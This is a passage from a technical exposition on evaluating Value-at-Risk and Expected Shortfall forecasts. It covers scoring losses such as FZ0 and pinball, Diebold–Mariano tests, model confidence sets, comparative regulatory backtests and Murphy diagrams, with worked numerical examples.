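The pinball loss is never negative, so an estimate made with hindsight can beat the true values by at most their own loss. FZ0 has no lower bound. If a program reports −10⁻¹² for both VaR and ES on one rising day in a year of 250, that day alone lowers the year's average loss by about 0.11, nearly as much as DH's advantage in the first table. This could happen with a thinly traded stock whose recorded price hardly moves during the day. Anyone who averages FZ0 over same-day estimates should therefore check the ES estimates closest to zero before interpreting the result.

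Partial knowledge causes a related problem. In the midday example, the correct ES is the morning return minus 1.459. On about 2% of days, the morning return is high enough to make this ES positive, meaning that even the worst 5% of outcomes average a gain. FZ0 is undefined for the correct forecast on those days.

### Hindsight and better information

An estimate can also legitimately have a lower loss than the "truth" if it uses more information. *The role of the information set for forecasting* (Holzmann and Eulert, 2014) proves the result mentioned earlier, that extra information never raises the expected loss of a correct forecast. The expected loss stays the same only if the extra information never changes the forecast. The proof uses the fact that, given the larger information set, the correct forecast has the lowest expected loss of all forecasts that can be made from that set. The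 forecast from the smaller set is one of these, because a forecaster can ignore the extra information. Averaging over all situations gives the result. The paper states it for a single target such as VaR, but the same steps work for VaR and ES together under a joint loss.

For VaR, they also express the gain in terms of risk, using the rescaled pinball loss. The minimum expected value of this loss is ES with the sign reversed, so more information makes the average ES less severe.

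They simulated returns from a GARCH model and scored two correct VaR forecasts over 300,000 days. One was the constant quantile of all returns, and the other was each day's quantile, computed from the true parameters and past returns.

| Level α | Constant VaR | VaR given past returns | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.354 | 1.303 | 4% |
| 5% | 2.225 | 1.895 | 15% |
| 1% | 3.627 | 2.511 | 31% |

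The gain shrinks as the horizon grows, because today's volatility is of little use in predicting the distant future. For 66-day returns, the gain was about 2% at both the 5% and 1% levels and was not statistically significant.

If the analyst had called the constant quantile the "truth", a good GARCH forecast would have beaten it by 15% at the 5% level. That is more than DH's advantage over the truth for normal returns, and it involves no hindsight. A truth computed from less information than the estimate is not a lower bound on the loss, and the size of the gap does not show whether the estimate won through hindsight or because the truth used less information. The test is whether someone could have computed the estimate before the scored return's period began.

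The methods compared by Gatta and colleagues fail this test. The parameters are constant and the days are independent, so past data add nothing once the true parameters are known. No forecast made at the opening can therefore have a lower expected loss than the true values, and better information from earlier days cannot explain the methods' results.

Extra information does not always lower the loss. Holzmann and Eulert construct two normal distributions with different spreads but the same α-quantile, and let a coin toss choose between them. Knowing the result of the toss doesn't change the VaR forecast, so it doesn't change the pinball loss. It can still lower a joint loss, because the two distributions differ in ES. If both have a 5% VaR of −1.645 and their standard deviations are 1 and 2, their ES values are −2.063 and −2.481. A forecaster who sees the toss has an expected FZ0 loss about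 0.004 lower than one who always reports the average of the two ES values.

The theorem compares only correct forecasts. A model that uses more data but estimates its parameters badly can have a higher loss than a simple model that is correct given less data. Pic, Dombry and colleagues (2024), in *Proper Scoring Rules for Multivariate Probabilistic Forecasts based on Aggregation and Transformation*, restate the result for whole forecast distributions, where calibrated forecasts rank by the information they carry. They warn that the theory offers no general guarantee about forecasts that are only close to the best one. Same-day estimates are not correct forecasts given the information available at either the opening or the close. The correct VaR is the true quantile at the opening and the return itself at the close.

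With real prices, hindsight and useful information are harder to separate, because volatility varies unpredictably. Suppose each day's standard deviation is either 0.5 or 1.5 with equal probability, and nobody knows which at the opening. The correct 5% VaR at the opening is then about −1.92, with an expected pinball loss of 0.132. An estimate based on the day's volatility, inferred from intraday prices, but on nothing about the direction of the return, would have an expected loss of 0.103, or 22% less. It would be a good measurement of that day's risk, though nobody could have used it as a forecast. In a simulation of this kind, the fair benchmark for a same-day estimate is the VaR given the day's volatility. Comparing the estimate with the VaR at the opening would be misleading, because the opening VaR measures risk before the day's volatility is known. Even the fair benchmark can score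 worse than an estimate that also uses part of the day's return.

Researchers who compare measures of realised volatility face a similar difficulty, since the quantity they want to measure cannot be observed even afterwards. Patton (2011), in *Data-based ranking of realised volatility estimators*, gives conditions under which researchers can still use data to rank these measures reliably as the number of days grows. Liu, Patton and Sheppard (2013), in *Does Anything Beat 5-Minute RV?*, use this method to compare almost 400 measures on 31 assets. The method replaces the unknown quantity with a proxy that may be noisy but must be right on average, and they mainly use the squared open-to-close return.

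No function of a day's return can play this role for VaR or ES. If a proxy were right on average for each of two distributions, its average under an equal mixture of them would be the average of the two true values. The VaR and ES of a mixture generally differ from that average, as in the earlier example with two assets.

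## Comparing forecasts on new data

Forecasts issued before the trading day begins cannot be based on that day's return, but their average losses still have sampling error. Anyone comparing two such forecasts has to judge whether chance could explain the difference in their average losses.

### From forecasts to a test statistic

Before seeing any results, the analyst should fix the loss function, the level and a rule for handling forecasts that the loss cannot score. Valid losses can rank imperfect forecasts differently, so an analyst who chooses the loss afterwards can pick one that favours a preferred model.

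The next step is to split the data by date. Many studies re-estimate each model every day rather than fitting it once on the early data, using either a rolling window of fixed length or an expanding window that keeps all past data. In *Neural Score-Driven Volatility and Risk Forecasting*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) refit six models daily on rolling windows of about 4,000 days. They also recompute the mean they subtract from returns, because a full-sample mean would carry information from the test days into the forecasts.

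On each test day, the analyst computes the loss of each forecast and takes the difference. Both losses depend on the same return, so much of their variation cancels. For standard normal returns at 5%, the pinball losses of the forecasts −1.645 and −1.80 each have a standard deviation of about 0.1, but their difference has a standard deviation of 0.030. An analyst who scored the two forecasts on separate sets of days would need about 23 times as many days for the same precision.

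The last step is the test that Diebold and Mariano proposed in 1995. Its statistic divides the mean difference, d̄, by its standard error:

T = d̄ / (σ̂/√n).

Loss differences on nearby days are often correlated, so σ̂² has to include their autocovariances. A common choice, from Newey and West, is

σ̂² = γ₀ + 2 Σ (1 − k/(K + 1)) γₖ, summed over lags k = 1 to K,

where γ₀ is the variance of the daily differences and γₖ is their autocovariance at lag k. If the two expected losses are equal, T is approximately standard normal in large samples.

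Suppose model A has an average FZ0 loss of 0.912 over 1,000 days and model B has 0.931, so the mean difference is −0.019. The daily differences have a variance of 0.0900 and autocorrelations of 0.10, 0.08, 0.06 and 0.04 at the first four lags. With K = 4, the weights are 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2, and

σ̂² = 0.0900 × [1 + 2(0.080 + 0.048 + 0.024 + 0.008)] = 0.1188.

The standard error is 0.0109 and T is −1.74. Without the autocovariances, the standard error would be 0.0095 and T would be −2.00, so model A's lead would wrongly appear significant in a two-sided test at the 5% level (critical value 1.96). Forecasts for longer horizons need more lags. For example, when ten-day returns are forecast every day, neighbouring outcomes overlap, so K should be at least nine.

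The normal approximation also requires the loss differences to have finite variance. Under the pinball loss at 5%, two forecasts' losses never differ by more than 0.95 times the distance between the forecasts, however far the market falls. Under FZ0, the difference in losses grows with the size of a crash whenever the ES forecasts differ, so one extreme day can dominate both d̄ and σ̂.

### How often the true values lose by chance

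Over 250 independent days, the expected difference in pinball loss between a forecast of −1.80 and the true VaR is 0.59 times its standard error, as calculated earlier. By the normal approximation, the true VaR therefore has the higher average loss in 28% of samples.

A slightly bad year is enough to give the cautious forecast, −1.80, a lower average loss than −1.645. This happens exactly when the observed share of returns at or below a threshold, averaged over all thresholds between the two forecasts, exceeds 5%. The expected share is 4.3%. Over 250 days, the average count must exceed 12.5 returns, and its expected value is 10.7.

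The table shows the same calculation for longer samples and for two comparisons under FZ0. The FZ0 comparisons use the earlier normal and t forecasts, which have the same VaR of −1.645 and differ only in ES.

| Returns and true values | Rival forecast | Loss | 250 days | 1,000 days | 2,500 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, VaR −1.645 | VaR −1.80 | Pinball | 28% | 12% | 3% |
| Normal, ES −2.063 | ES −2.47 | FZ0 | 11% | 0.7% | below 0.1% |
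| Student's t, ES −2.47 | ES −2.063 | FZ0 | 29% | 13% | 4% |

The chance of a wrong ranking is much higher in the last row than in the row above it, although the difference in expected loss is about the same. With fat tails, most of the evidence against the normal forecast comes from rare crashes, and a year without one favours the forecast that understates them. The normal approximation also understates the chance of a wrong ranking here. Allowing for the skewness of the losses raises the 250-day figure to about a third.

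Ranking two forecasts only requires one average to be lower than the other, but showing that the difference is statistically significant takes much more data. In about 15% of 250-day samples, a one-sided test at the 5% significance level detects that −1.80 is worse than the true VaR. Raising that share to 80% would take about 4,400 days, or more than 17 years.

### Published results for joint losses

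In the 2015 simulation described earlier, one forecaster sees each day's mean return and the other does not. Fissler and colleagues scored both forecasters' VaR and ES at 2.5% with the logistic joint loss. The better-informed forecaster scored significantly better in 87.22% of the 250-day samples, using a one-sided test at the 5% level. The test was inconclusive in the other 12.78%. When they compared 1% VaR forecasts under the pinball loss, the better-informed forecaster won at a similar rate, 88.23%.

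These rates apply to an unusually large difference in forecast quality. The uninformed forecaster's expected pinball loss is 41% higher than the informed one's, whereas the expected losses of competing risk models for the same asset usually differ by a few per cent or less. Even with a gap this large, a year of data was inconclusive in about one case in eight.

Nolde and Ziegel (2017), in *Elicitability and Backtesting*, simulated a longer record of returns from a GARCH model with skewed, fat-tailed shocks. They compared the true conditional values with estimates from nine methods over 5,000 test days. The comparisons covered VaR, the VaR–ES pair and expectiles (a third type of risk measure), each at three levels and under two losses. The true values ranked first in all 18 comparisons, whereas they never ranked first in the same-day study by Gatta and colleagues.

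Nolde and Ziegel also found that rankings needed at least 1,000 test days to become reasonably stable. They warn that a short, unrepresentative sample can badly distort the results even when the process generating the returns stays the same.

### Models and forecasting methods

In practice, forecasts come from estimated parameters, so a model can lose a comparison because it is wrong or because the analyst estimated it poorly. Econometricians have two frameworks for dealing with this, each for a different question.

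West (1996) compares models at the parameter values that estimation would reach with unlimited data. It treats estimation error as a nuisance and corrects the test's standard error for it. The correction disappears in large samples if the analyst fits and ranks the models with the same loss, because small parameter errors around the minimum barely change the expected loss.

Giacomini and White (2006) compare forecasting methods as a forecaster would use them. A method includes the model, the estimation technique and the length of the estimation window, and its estimation error counts against it. Their theory requires a window of limited length, so it covers rolling windows but not expanding ones.

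The two questions can have opposite answers. For example, daily returns might have a mean of 0.05% and a standard deviation of 1%. One model estimates both numbers, while a simpler one sets the mean to zero and estimates only the standard deviation. Only the larger model is correct. The average of n daily returns has a standard error of 1%/√n, which exceeds 0.05% until n reaches 400. With a 250-day window, the estimated mean therefore has a larger typical error (about 0.063%) than zero does (0.05%). An error in the mean shifts the VaR and ES forecasts by the same amount, so the simpler model has the lower expected loss on new days. West's framework still ranks the larger model higher, whatever the window length.

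If the true mean were exactly zero, the two models would give identical forecasts at their best parameters. The loss difference in West's comparison would then be zero every day, and the normal approximation for the usual Diebold–Mariano statistic would not be valid. With a rolling window, the forecasts still differ because the estimated mean is never exactly zero.

The simulation by Nolde and Ziegel indicates the scale of estimation error. At the 2.5% level, the true values had an average FZ0 loss of 0.189. The best of the nine estimated methods, which used the correct model with parameters estimated from the previous 500 days, had a loss of 0.220. Estimation error alone therefore added about 0.031 to the loss in this series. Replacing the skewed shock distribution with a symmetric one added only another 0.013 when the method estimated the tail separately with extreme value theory, which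 fits a distribution to the largest shocks.

A larger model can be less accurate even when its extra parameters describe a real feature of the data. In one of the simulations in *Quantile-based modeling of scale dynamics in financial returns*, the shocks follow a t distribution with 20 degrees of freedom, which is close to normal. A GARCH model with skewed t shocks includes that distribution as a special case, unlike one with normal shocks, though neither has exactly the right equation for volatility. With 1,250 days of data, the normal version came closer to the true VaR at two of the three levels.

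| Level α | Mean absolute error, normal GARCH | Mean absolute error, skewed t GARCH |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.044 | 0.047 |
| 2.5% | 0.056 | 0.060 |
| 1% | 0.086 | 0.080 |

At 1%, the thickness of the tail matters more, and the extra parameters are worth estimating.

The length of the estimation window can also change a ranking. Taylor and Wang compared 19 ways of combining forecasts, along with a benchmark that selects a single method, and then repeated the comparison with windows of 900 days instead of 1,800. Every combination improved with the shorter windows, but in the pool of 90 methods, a trimmed mean that drops the least severe forecasts before averaging fell from second place to fourteenth out of 20.

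Estimation error affects tests of a single forecast too. Du and colleagues show that it can make an optimal ES model fail a conventional calibration test, even on held-out data.

### Many rivals

The true VaR is less likely to rank first when it is compared with more forecasts. Suppose the true VaR is −1.645 and the other forecasts are −1.80 and −1.50. Over 250 days, −1.80 scores better than the true VaR in 28% of samples, and −1.50 does so in 29%. Both cannot score better in the same sample, because the first does so when there are too many low returns and the second when there are too few. The true VaR therefore ranks first in only about 44% of samples. This share rises to 75% with 1,000 days and 93% with 2,500.

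Testing every pair of forecasts would produce many false findings. The usual alternative is the model confidence set, which Hansen, Lunde and Nason introduced in 2011. It starts with all the models and tests whether they have the same expected loss, using the largest standardised difference between them. If the test rejects equality, the procedure removes the worst model and tests the rest again, repeating this until the test no longer rejects. The critical values come from a bootstrap that resamples blocks of consecutive days, which preserves the correlation between nearby losses. In large samples, a 75% set contains the best model with probability at least 75%.

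A large set usually means that the data cannot separate the models, so membership is weak evidence of quality. In Zhao and colleagues' comparison of six models on eight stock indices, a volatility model with Student's t shocks had the highest pinball loss in five markets but stayed in the 75% set in all eight. One of the neural network models had a lower loss than the t model in six markets but dropped out of the set in three. So in at least one market, the procedure removed a model with a lower average loss than one it kept.

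This can happen because elimination depends on standardised loss differences. If two models make similar forecasts, their loss difference varies little from day to day, so even a small average difference can be significant. A model with very different forecasts has a more variable loss difference, so it can avoid elimination even with a higher average loss.

The procedure accounts only for the models the analyst includes. If the analyst tries fifty specifications on the test period and enters the best five, the confidence set treats those five as if they had been chosen in advance.

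Reusing a test period in this way produces a selection bias. If 20 forecasts are exactly as good as a benchmark, and their mean loss differences from it are independent, the chance that at least one appears significantly better in a one-sided 5% test is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. On average, the one with the lowest mean loss leads the benchmark by 1.87 standard errors. With the standard error of 0.0109 from the worked example, that is a lead of 0.020, slightly more than model A's lead over model B. Real forecasts for the same asset are correlated, which reduces the bias but does not remove it.

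Choosing the method with the lowest past loss can work poorly on new data. Taylor and Wang test a benchmark that uses, each day, the individual method with the lowest joint loss over the previous 1,800 days. With 90 methods, it had the worst average rank of the 20 approaches. It did better with six methods, and tied for fourth place with the 900-day windows. This is consistent with selection bias, because luck affects the lowest past loss among 90 methods more than the lowest among six.

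The safest remedy is to choose a model on one period and score only that model on a later one. Zhao and colleagues did this in part. They chose the size of their neural network on S&P 500 data from before 2020 and began the test period in January 2020, but they reported test results for four versions of the network. A reader who uses these results to pick the best version needs new data to find out how good it is.

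### Loss differences in recent studies

In that study, the test period ran to May 2026 and had about 1,600 days per market. Across the eight markets, the gap in 2.5% pinball loss between the best and worst of the six models ranged from 0.5% in Japan to 4.6% in Hong Kong.

The differences also depended heavily on the first half of 2020, when the pandemic hit markets. On the S&P 500, the model with the lowest joint loss over the full period had a loss 0.059 a day lower than the model with normal shocks. The first half of 2020 contains about 8% of the test days but accounts for nearly 60% of this gap. In Hong Kong, the model with Student's t shocks had the lowest pinball and joint losses over the full period but ranked fifth of six on both during those six months.

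More data and more models do not necessarily produce a clear winner. *Quantile-based modeling of scale dynamics in financial returns* compares 28 models on eight indices over 4,106 test days, or about 16 years. Under the joint loss, the paper's proposed model ranked best overall at 2.5% and 5%, but a GARCH model with skewed t shocks ranked above it at 1%. Taylor and Wang used 1,800 test days for each of six indices. Most of the combinations in their study remained in the 75% confidence set for at least four indices under every loss.

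Nolde and Ziegel used an even longer record, with 10,920 test days for the NASDAQ index up to 2016. Five of their six methods had average FZ0 losses between 0.960 and 0.969. The sixth, a GARCH model that took its VaR and ES directly from the normal distribution, had an average loss of 1.049. Its tail was clearly badly misspecified, but the ranking of the other five methods remained uncertain even with forty years of data.

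### The three-zone comparative backtest

Banking supervisors already sort VaR models into green, yellow and red zones by counting exceedances. Fissler and colleagues proposed a version based on comparison, in which the bank's internal model competes against a standard model that the regulator has agreed to. The Diebold–Mariano statistic, computed as the internal model's loss minus the standard model's, determines the zone:

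| Zone | Statistic, at 5% significance | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Below −1.645 | The internal model is significantly better |
| Yellow | Between −1.645 and 1.645 | The data do not settle the matter |
| Red | Above 1.645 | The internal model is significantly worse |

Whether the yellow zone counts as a pass determines who bears the burden of proof. If it does, the regulator has to show that the bank's model is worse, but if only green counts, the bank has to show that its model is better. Fissler and colleagues compare the stricter rule to drug approval, where a company has to show that a medicine works. They argue that this rule would encourage banks to improve their models.

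Nolde and Ziegel argue for adding such a comparison to the existing tests. In their simulation, many misspecified methods passed the traditional tests, although their forecasts would have implied different amounts of capital. A bank that only has to pass has a reason to choose the passing model with the lowest capital requirement, whereas a consistent loss rewards accuracy. They recommend a calibration test first, then a comparison against the standard model for banks that pass. The calibration test is needed because a bank could beat a poor standard model and still have poor forecasts.

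The regulator would have to supply a suitable standard model. The fallback formulas for banks without an approved model do not produce VaR or ES forecasts, so they cannot serve as one. Nolde and Ziegel suggest a GARCH model with skewed t shocks that estimates the tail from past standardised returns. For ES, they favour the FZ0 loss, partly because its rankings do not depend on the unit of returns.

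The test's low power is a serious practical objection. Suppose a bank reports the true 5% VaR of −1.645 every day and the standard model reports −1.80. After 250 days, the bank has about a 15% chance of being in the green zone, an 84% chance of being in the yellow zone and a 1% chance of being in the red zone. Even after ten years, the chance of green is only about 60%. Accepting only green would therefore reject most banks with perfect models, while accepting yellow as well would rarely catch a moderately bad model. The test is better suited to large differences, such as the one in the simulation by Fissler and colleagues.

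Comparing forecasts under a consistent loss also penalises a bank for overstating its risk. A bank that reports a VaR of −1.80 can end up in the red zone against a standard model that reports the true value of −1.645. The standard VaR backtest, by contrast, is one-sided, because regulators do not mind if a bank holds more capital than it needs. Penalising overstatement is reasonable if the aim is accuracy, but a supervisor mainly concerned with solvency may not want to do so.

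An average score can hide the fact that a model does well in calm markets and badly in a crisis. Giacomini and White's framework includes a test of whether past information predicts which forecast will do better. Nolde and Ziegel considered a similar approach for the backtest but did not pursue it, because it could favour one model in some conditions and its rival in others, leaving the regulator without a clear decision. They also acknowledge that when a VaR–ES pair fails the comparison, the result does not show whether the VaR forecast, the ES forecast or both were at fault.

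## When valid losses rank the forecasts differently

With unlimited data, every strictly consistent loss ranks the true values first. But consistency guarantees little about how a loss ranks two wrong forecasts, and real forecasts are nearly always somewhat wrong.

Suppose returns are standard normal and two forecasters report the true 5% VaR of −1.645. The true ES is −2.063. One forecaster reports an ES of −1.69, which understates the risk by 18%, and the other reports −2.52, which overstates it by 22%. The table shows how much each forecast's expected loss exceeds that of the true values.

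| Loss | ES forecast −1.69 | ES forecast −2.52 | Ranked higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| FZ0 | 0.0211 | 0.0185 | −2.52 |
| Logistic | 0.0083 | 0.0081 | −2.52 |
| Square-root | 0.00708 | 0.00710 | −1.69, barely |
| Squared error, using the true VaR | 0.138 | 0.206 | −1.69 |

All four losses are valid here, and more data would not resolve the disagreement, because these are expected losses.

### When all valid losses agree

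Patton (2019), in *Comparing Possibly Misspecified Forecasts*, gives three conditions under which every consistent loss ranks two forecasts in the same order. The conditions are that both forecasters use correctly specified models, neither model has estimation error, and one forecaster knows everything the other knows. Holzmann and Eulert's argument, described earlier, then implies that the better-informed forecast has the lower expected loss under any consistent loss. Patton proves this for means, quantiles and whole distributions, and the same argument works for VaR and ES together.

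If any one of the conditions fails, the ranking can depend on the loss. Patton shows this with forecasts of a mean, scored by a family of losses that includes squared error and can give extra weight to high or low values:

- **Misspecified models.** The outcome depends on its last five values. One forecaster simply repeats the last value, and another averages the last two. Squared error favours the first, but losses further from squared error favour the second.
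- **Estimation error.** A correct model with five lags competes with a smaller model with two, both fitted to 36 observations. The correct model wins under squared error and loses under more uneven weights.
- **Different information.** One forecaster sees a signal that moves the outcome up or down by 1 every period. The other sees only a rare crisis, which has a 5% probability and lowers the outcome by 5. Both use their information perfectly. Losses that emphasise low values favour the forecaster who sees the crisis coming, and losses that emphasise high values favour the other.

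The third case is common in finance, where one model might use option prices and another intraday returns. In a simulation of daily returns, Patton compared a forecaster who knows the changing mean but assumes constant volatility with one who knows the changing volatility but assumes a constant mean. For the 5% quantile, the volatility forecaster had the lower average loss under every quantile loss he tried. For the 25% quantile, the ranking depended on the loss, and it switched at a loss close to the pinball loss. Volatility has a larger effect on quantiles far from the centre, so in this example the ranking was more robust for the 5% VaR than for the 25% quantile.

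All losses can also agree under weaker conditions. In *Generic Conditions for Forecast Dominance*, Krüger and Ziegel (2019) study mean forecasts for which the outcome averages x whenever the forecast is x. One such forecast beats another under every consistent loss exactly when it is more variable, in the sense that it has the larger average under every convex function. The two forecasters need not share any information. For example, let the outcome be the sum of four independent variables with the same distribution and mean zero. A forecaster who sees two of them beats one who sees only one of the other two, whatever the distribution is. The result also applies to ES forecasts issued with the same VaR, because a joint loss then compares them as forecasts of the mean of the adjusted return defined earlier.

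### FZ0 penalises understated ES more heavily

When the VaR forecast is correct, the expected FZ0 loss depends on the ES forecast only through its ratio r to the true ES. Putting e = r × ES into the formula for the expected loss and subtracting the minimum gives

excess loss = 1/r + log r − 1.

| ES forecast as a multiple of the true ES | Excess FZ0 loss |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.307 |
| 0.8 | 0.027 |
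| 0.9 | 0.0057 |
| 1.1 | 0.0044 |
| 1.2 | 0.016 |
| 2.0 | 0.193 |

The penalty is roughly symmetric for small errors, but the asymmetry grows with the error. Understating ES by 18% raises the expected loss as much as overstating it by nearly 24%, and halving ES raises it as much as multiplying ES by about 2.5. If two models have errors of similar size in opposite directions, the more cautious one therefore has the lower expected FZ0 loss. A risk manager may welcome this, but the forecast with the lower expected loss is not always closer to the truth. In the opening example, the two expected losses differ by only 0.0025, and detecting that gap reliably would take more than 200,000 days of data. The advantage of the more cautious model would be easier to detect if the errors were larger.

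The formula is the same as that of QLIKE, a standard loss for volatility forecasts. For other joint losses with a correct VaR forecast, the excess loss is

H(ES) − H(e) − G₂(e)(ES − e),

with H and G₂ as in the Fissler–Ziegel class. For the square-root loss, this gives equal penalties for an ES forecast that is twice the truth and one that is half of it.

The pinball loss can also favour the forecast further from the true VaR. For standard normal returns at 5%, a VaR forecast of −1.2 is 0.44 from the true value and has an expected loss of 0.116. A forecast of −2.2 is 0.56 away but has a slightly lower expected loss of 0.115. Returns are denser above the true quantile than below it, so an error towards zero changes the number of exceedances more than an equal error away from zero.

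### What consistency guarantees about wrong forecasts

Fissler and Ziegel (2018), in *Order-Sensitivity and Equivariance of Scoring Functions*, examine when a loss also ranks wrong forecasts sensibly. For a single number such as VaR, under mild conditions, every strictly consistent loss gives the closer of two forecasts on the same side of the truth a lower expected loss. If the true VaR is −1.645, a forecast of −1.80 therefore beats one of −2.06 under every such loss.

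The guarantee does not extend to forecasts on opposite sides of the true value. Fissler and Ziegel prove that, for a sufficiently rich set of distributions, no quantile loss with a smooth expected value always ranks the closer forecast higher. For the mean, squared error is essentially the only loss that does.

With two numbers, "between" can have more than one meaning. The strictest requires the expected loss to fall whenever one of the two forecasts improves and the other gets no worse. Fissler and Ziegel show that this is possible only if each number is elicitable by itself, so it is impossible for VaR and ES because ES is not. In an earlier example, correcting only the ES forecast raised the expected FZ0 loss because the VaR forecast was still wrong.

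A weaker version does hold for FZ0. If a forecaster moves VaR and ES in a straight line towards their true values, so that both errors shrink by the same proportion, the expected loss always falls. This follows from the convexity of M(q), the expected rescaled pinball loss. Write s for −e, D for M(q) minus its minimum, and t for the share of the original errors that remains. The slope of the expected loss in t is then at least

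[D × (−ES)/t + t × (original ES error)²]/s²,

which is positive unless the forecast is already correct. FZ0 can thus be trusted to reward a model that improves both forecasts in proportion, but not necessarily one that improves only ES.

### Murphy diagrams

An analyst can also check whether a ranking holds for many losses at once. Ziegel, Krüger and colleagues (2017), in *Murphy Diagrams*, do this for VaR and ES by splitting joint losses into elementary ones, much as Ehm and colleagues did for quantiles. The elementary loss for an ES threshold v is

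1{v ≤ e}[1{y ≤ q}(q − y)/α − q + v] + 1{v ≤ y}(y − v).

The last term is the same for all forecasts. The rest has an expected value of M(q) + v if the ES forecast is at or above v, and zero otherwise. If the VaR forecast is correct, M(q) is −ES, so the expected loss depends only on whether the ES forecast is on the correct side of v. A forecast on the wrong side raises the expected loss by the distance between v and the true ES.

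The table applies this to the two forecasts from the opening example.

| Threshold v | Excess loss, ES forecast −1.69 | Excess loss, ES forecast −2.52 |
|---|---|---|
| −1.6 | 0 | 0 |
| −1.8 | 0.263 | 0 |
| −2.0 | 0.063 | 0 |
| −2.2 | 0 | 0.137 |
| −2.4 | 0 | 0.337 |
| −2.6 | 0 | 0 |

Every joint loss with G₁ = 0 is a weighted sum of these elementary losses, and the weight on threshold v is the slope of G₂ at v. For FZ0 the weight is 1/v², so a threshold of −1 gets four times the weight of one at −2. This explains FZ0's asymmetry, because understating ES produces errors at thresholds closer to zero, where the weights are larger.

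Ziegel and colleagues also give the elementary loss an economic meaning. A trader can collect a premium of α(q − v) by selling a put option that pays the buyer q − y when the return y falls below q. With q = −1.645 and v = −2.2, the premium is 0.0278 and the expected payout is 0.0209, so selling is profitable on average. A trader with an ES forecast of −1.69 sells the option. One with a forecast of −2.52 declines and forgoes an expected profit of 0.0069, which is the 0.137 in the table multiplied by α.

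A Murphy diagram plots each forecast's average elementary loss against the threshold. If one curve is never above the other, that forecast has the lower average loss under every joint loss with G₁ = 0, including FZ0 and the square-root loss. A forecast dominates another if this holds for the expected losses. If the curves cross, the ranking depends on which loss in this class is used. At very low thresholds, the elementary loss approaches the pinball loss divided by α, so the left end of the diagram compares only the VaR forecasts. Losses with a separate VaR term, such as the logistic loss with G₁(q) = q, require a second diagram for VaR thresholds.

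Because sampling error affects the curves, Ziegel and colleagues add a test. It compares the two forecasts at each threshold in a grid and corrects for multiple comparisons by repeatedly swapping the forecasts' labels on randomly chosen days. The null hypothesis is that one specified method dominates the other, so failing to reject it does not prove dominance. The test worked well in simulations with 500 days, although its theory is incomplete.

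They applied it to 2.5% forecasts for the S&P 500 and the German DAX from 2006 to 2016. They compared the HEAVY model, which uses intraday data to forecast volatility, with a GARCH model and with historical simulation, which takes VaR and ES from the last 1,500 returns. HEAVY had the lowest average loss at the vast majority of thresholds. For both indices, the test rejected the hypothesis that historical simulation dominates HEAVY, but did not reject the hypothesis that HEAVY dominates historical simulation. It also rejected dominance of GARCH over HEAVY for the S&P 500 (p-value below 0.001), but not for the DAX (0.174), where the data were compatible with dominance in either direction.

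On the S&P 500, historical simulation had exceedances on 2.9% of days, closer to the intended 2.5% than HEAVY's 4.2%. But historical simulation still had clearly higher losses, because its forecasts adjusted slowly to changes in volatility.

Other tests also cover whole families of losses. *Testing Forecast Accuracy of Expectiles and Quantiles* (2017) does this for quantiles and expectiles. *Comparing Predictive Accuracy in the Presence of a Loss Function Shape Parameter* (Barendse and Patton, 2021) proposes tests for losses that vary with a parameter, and reports that existing methods fail as the number of parameter values grows. A simpler check is to report a few losses side by side, as *A dynamic factor semiparametric model for VaR and expected shortfall* does. If one forecast has the lower average loss under each of them, it also has the lower average under any positively weighted sum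 of them, but other losses may still rank the forecasts differently.

### A squared loss that needs the true VaR

Some apparent disagreements arise because one of the losses is not valid for the forecasts at hand. Barrera and colleagues proposed fitting ES, once VaR is known, by minimising

(e − q + (q − y)⁺/α)².

This is the squared distance between the ES forecast and the adjusted return, the criterion in the squared-error row of the opening table. It works with the true VaR but fails with the models' own VaR forecasts, because a VaR forecast that is too low reduces the loss.

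The effect is large even for a small VaR error. For standard normal returns at 5%, the true values have an expected squared loss of 6.08. A VaR forecast of −1.80 with an ES forecast of −2.09 reduces the expected loss to 4.01. With the same VaR forecast, an ES forecast of −3.5, which is about 70% too severe, still has a lower expected loss than the true values, at 6.01.

In *CAESar*, Gatta, Lillo and Mazzarisi (2024) compared their model of the same name with seven others on simulated GARCH returns. They fitted each model to 1,500 days and scored it on the next 250, using both the squared loss and FZ0. The two losses often disagreed about the best model. Because the true ES was known, they could also measure each forecast's distance from it, and FZ0's results were closer to those based on distance.

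For one set of normal returns at the 1% level, a neural network that averages several quantile forecasts had the lowest squared loss of all eight models, 0.0013 compared with 0.0022 for CAESar. But the network's mean absolute error in ES was more than four times CAESar's, 0.0129 compared with 0.0028. CAESar also had a lower FZ0 loss, 1.056 compared with 1.270.

To find the cause, Gatta and colleagues recalculated the squared loss on 20 series with the true VaR in place of each model's estimate. The squared loss and FZ0 then agreed on the best two models in 19 of the 20 series, up from 9 with the estimated VaR. This suggests that the models' VaR errors caused most of the conflict. With real data the true VaR is unknown, so an analyst who wants to use the squared loss should at least give every model the same VaR forecast.

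Gatta and colleagues averaged the results for two of the competing models without the series on which those models gave unrealistic forecasts. These two averages require some caution because they cover an easier set of series than the other models' averages do.

### Choosing a loss

If the user knows what forecast errors cost, the loss should reflect those costs. Fissler and Ziegel distinguish this case from the one in which the loss is only used to rank forecasts. For example, a trading desk that must cut its positions when forecast ES falls below −3% cares mainly about thresholds near −3%. A Murphy diagram shows which model does better at those thresholds, while an overall average could hide the difference.

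When the costs are unknown, the choice of loss depends partly on how much volatile periods should count. Suppose ES is −1% on a calm day and −5% on a turbulent day, and a forecast with the correct VaR overstates ES by 10% on both. FZ0 gives the two errors the same expected penalty. The square-root loss penalises the turbulent day's error 2.2 times as heavily, and squared error 25 times. FZ0 therefore suits a user who cares about relative errors. A user who cares about errors in money terms may prefer a loss that weights turbulent periods more heavily, although its rankings may then depend mostly on a few crises.

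FZ0 ranks forecasts the same way whatever the unit of returns, which is especially useful when a study combines assets with very different volatilities. However, the loss can be very large when the ES forecast is close to zero. For example, if a currency with a managed exchange rate has a VaR forecast of −0.08% and an ES forecast of −0.10%, and it falls by 1%, the FZ0 loss for that day is about 182. This adds 0.73 to the average over a 250-day year. The logistic loss for the same day is about 9 with returns in percent. It also allows positive ES forecasts, but its rankings depend on the unit.

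Fat tails also limit the choice of loss. The expected FZ0 loss exists if returns have a finite mean, whereas the expected squared loss also needs a finite variance in the lower tail. In the fattest-tailed series in the CAESar study, average squared losses at the 1% level ranged from about 1 to 2,320 across the eight models, compared with 3.7 to 18.2 for FZ0. Extreme days can still have a large influence under FZ0.

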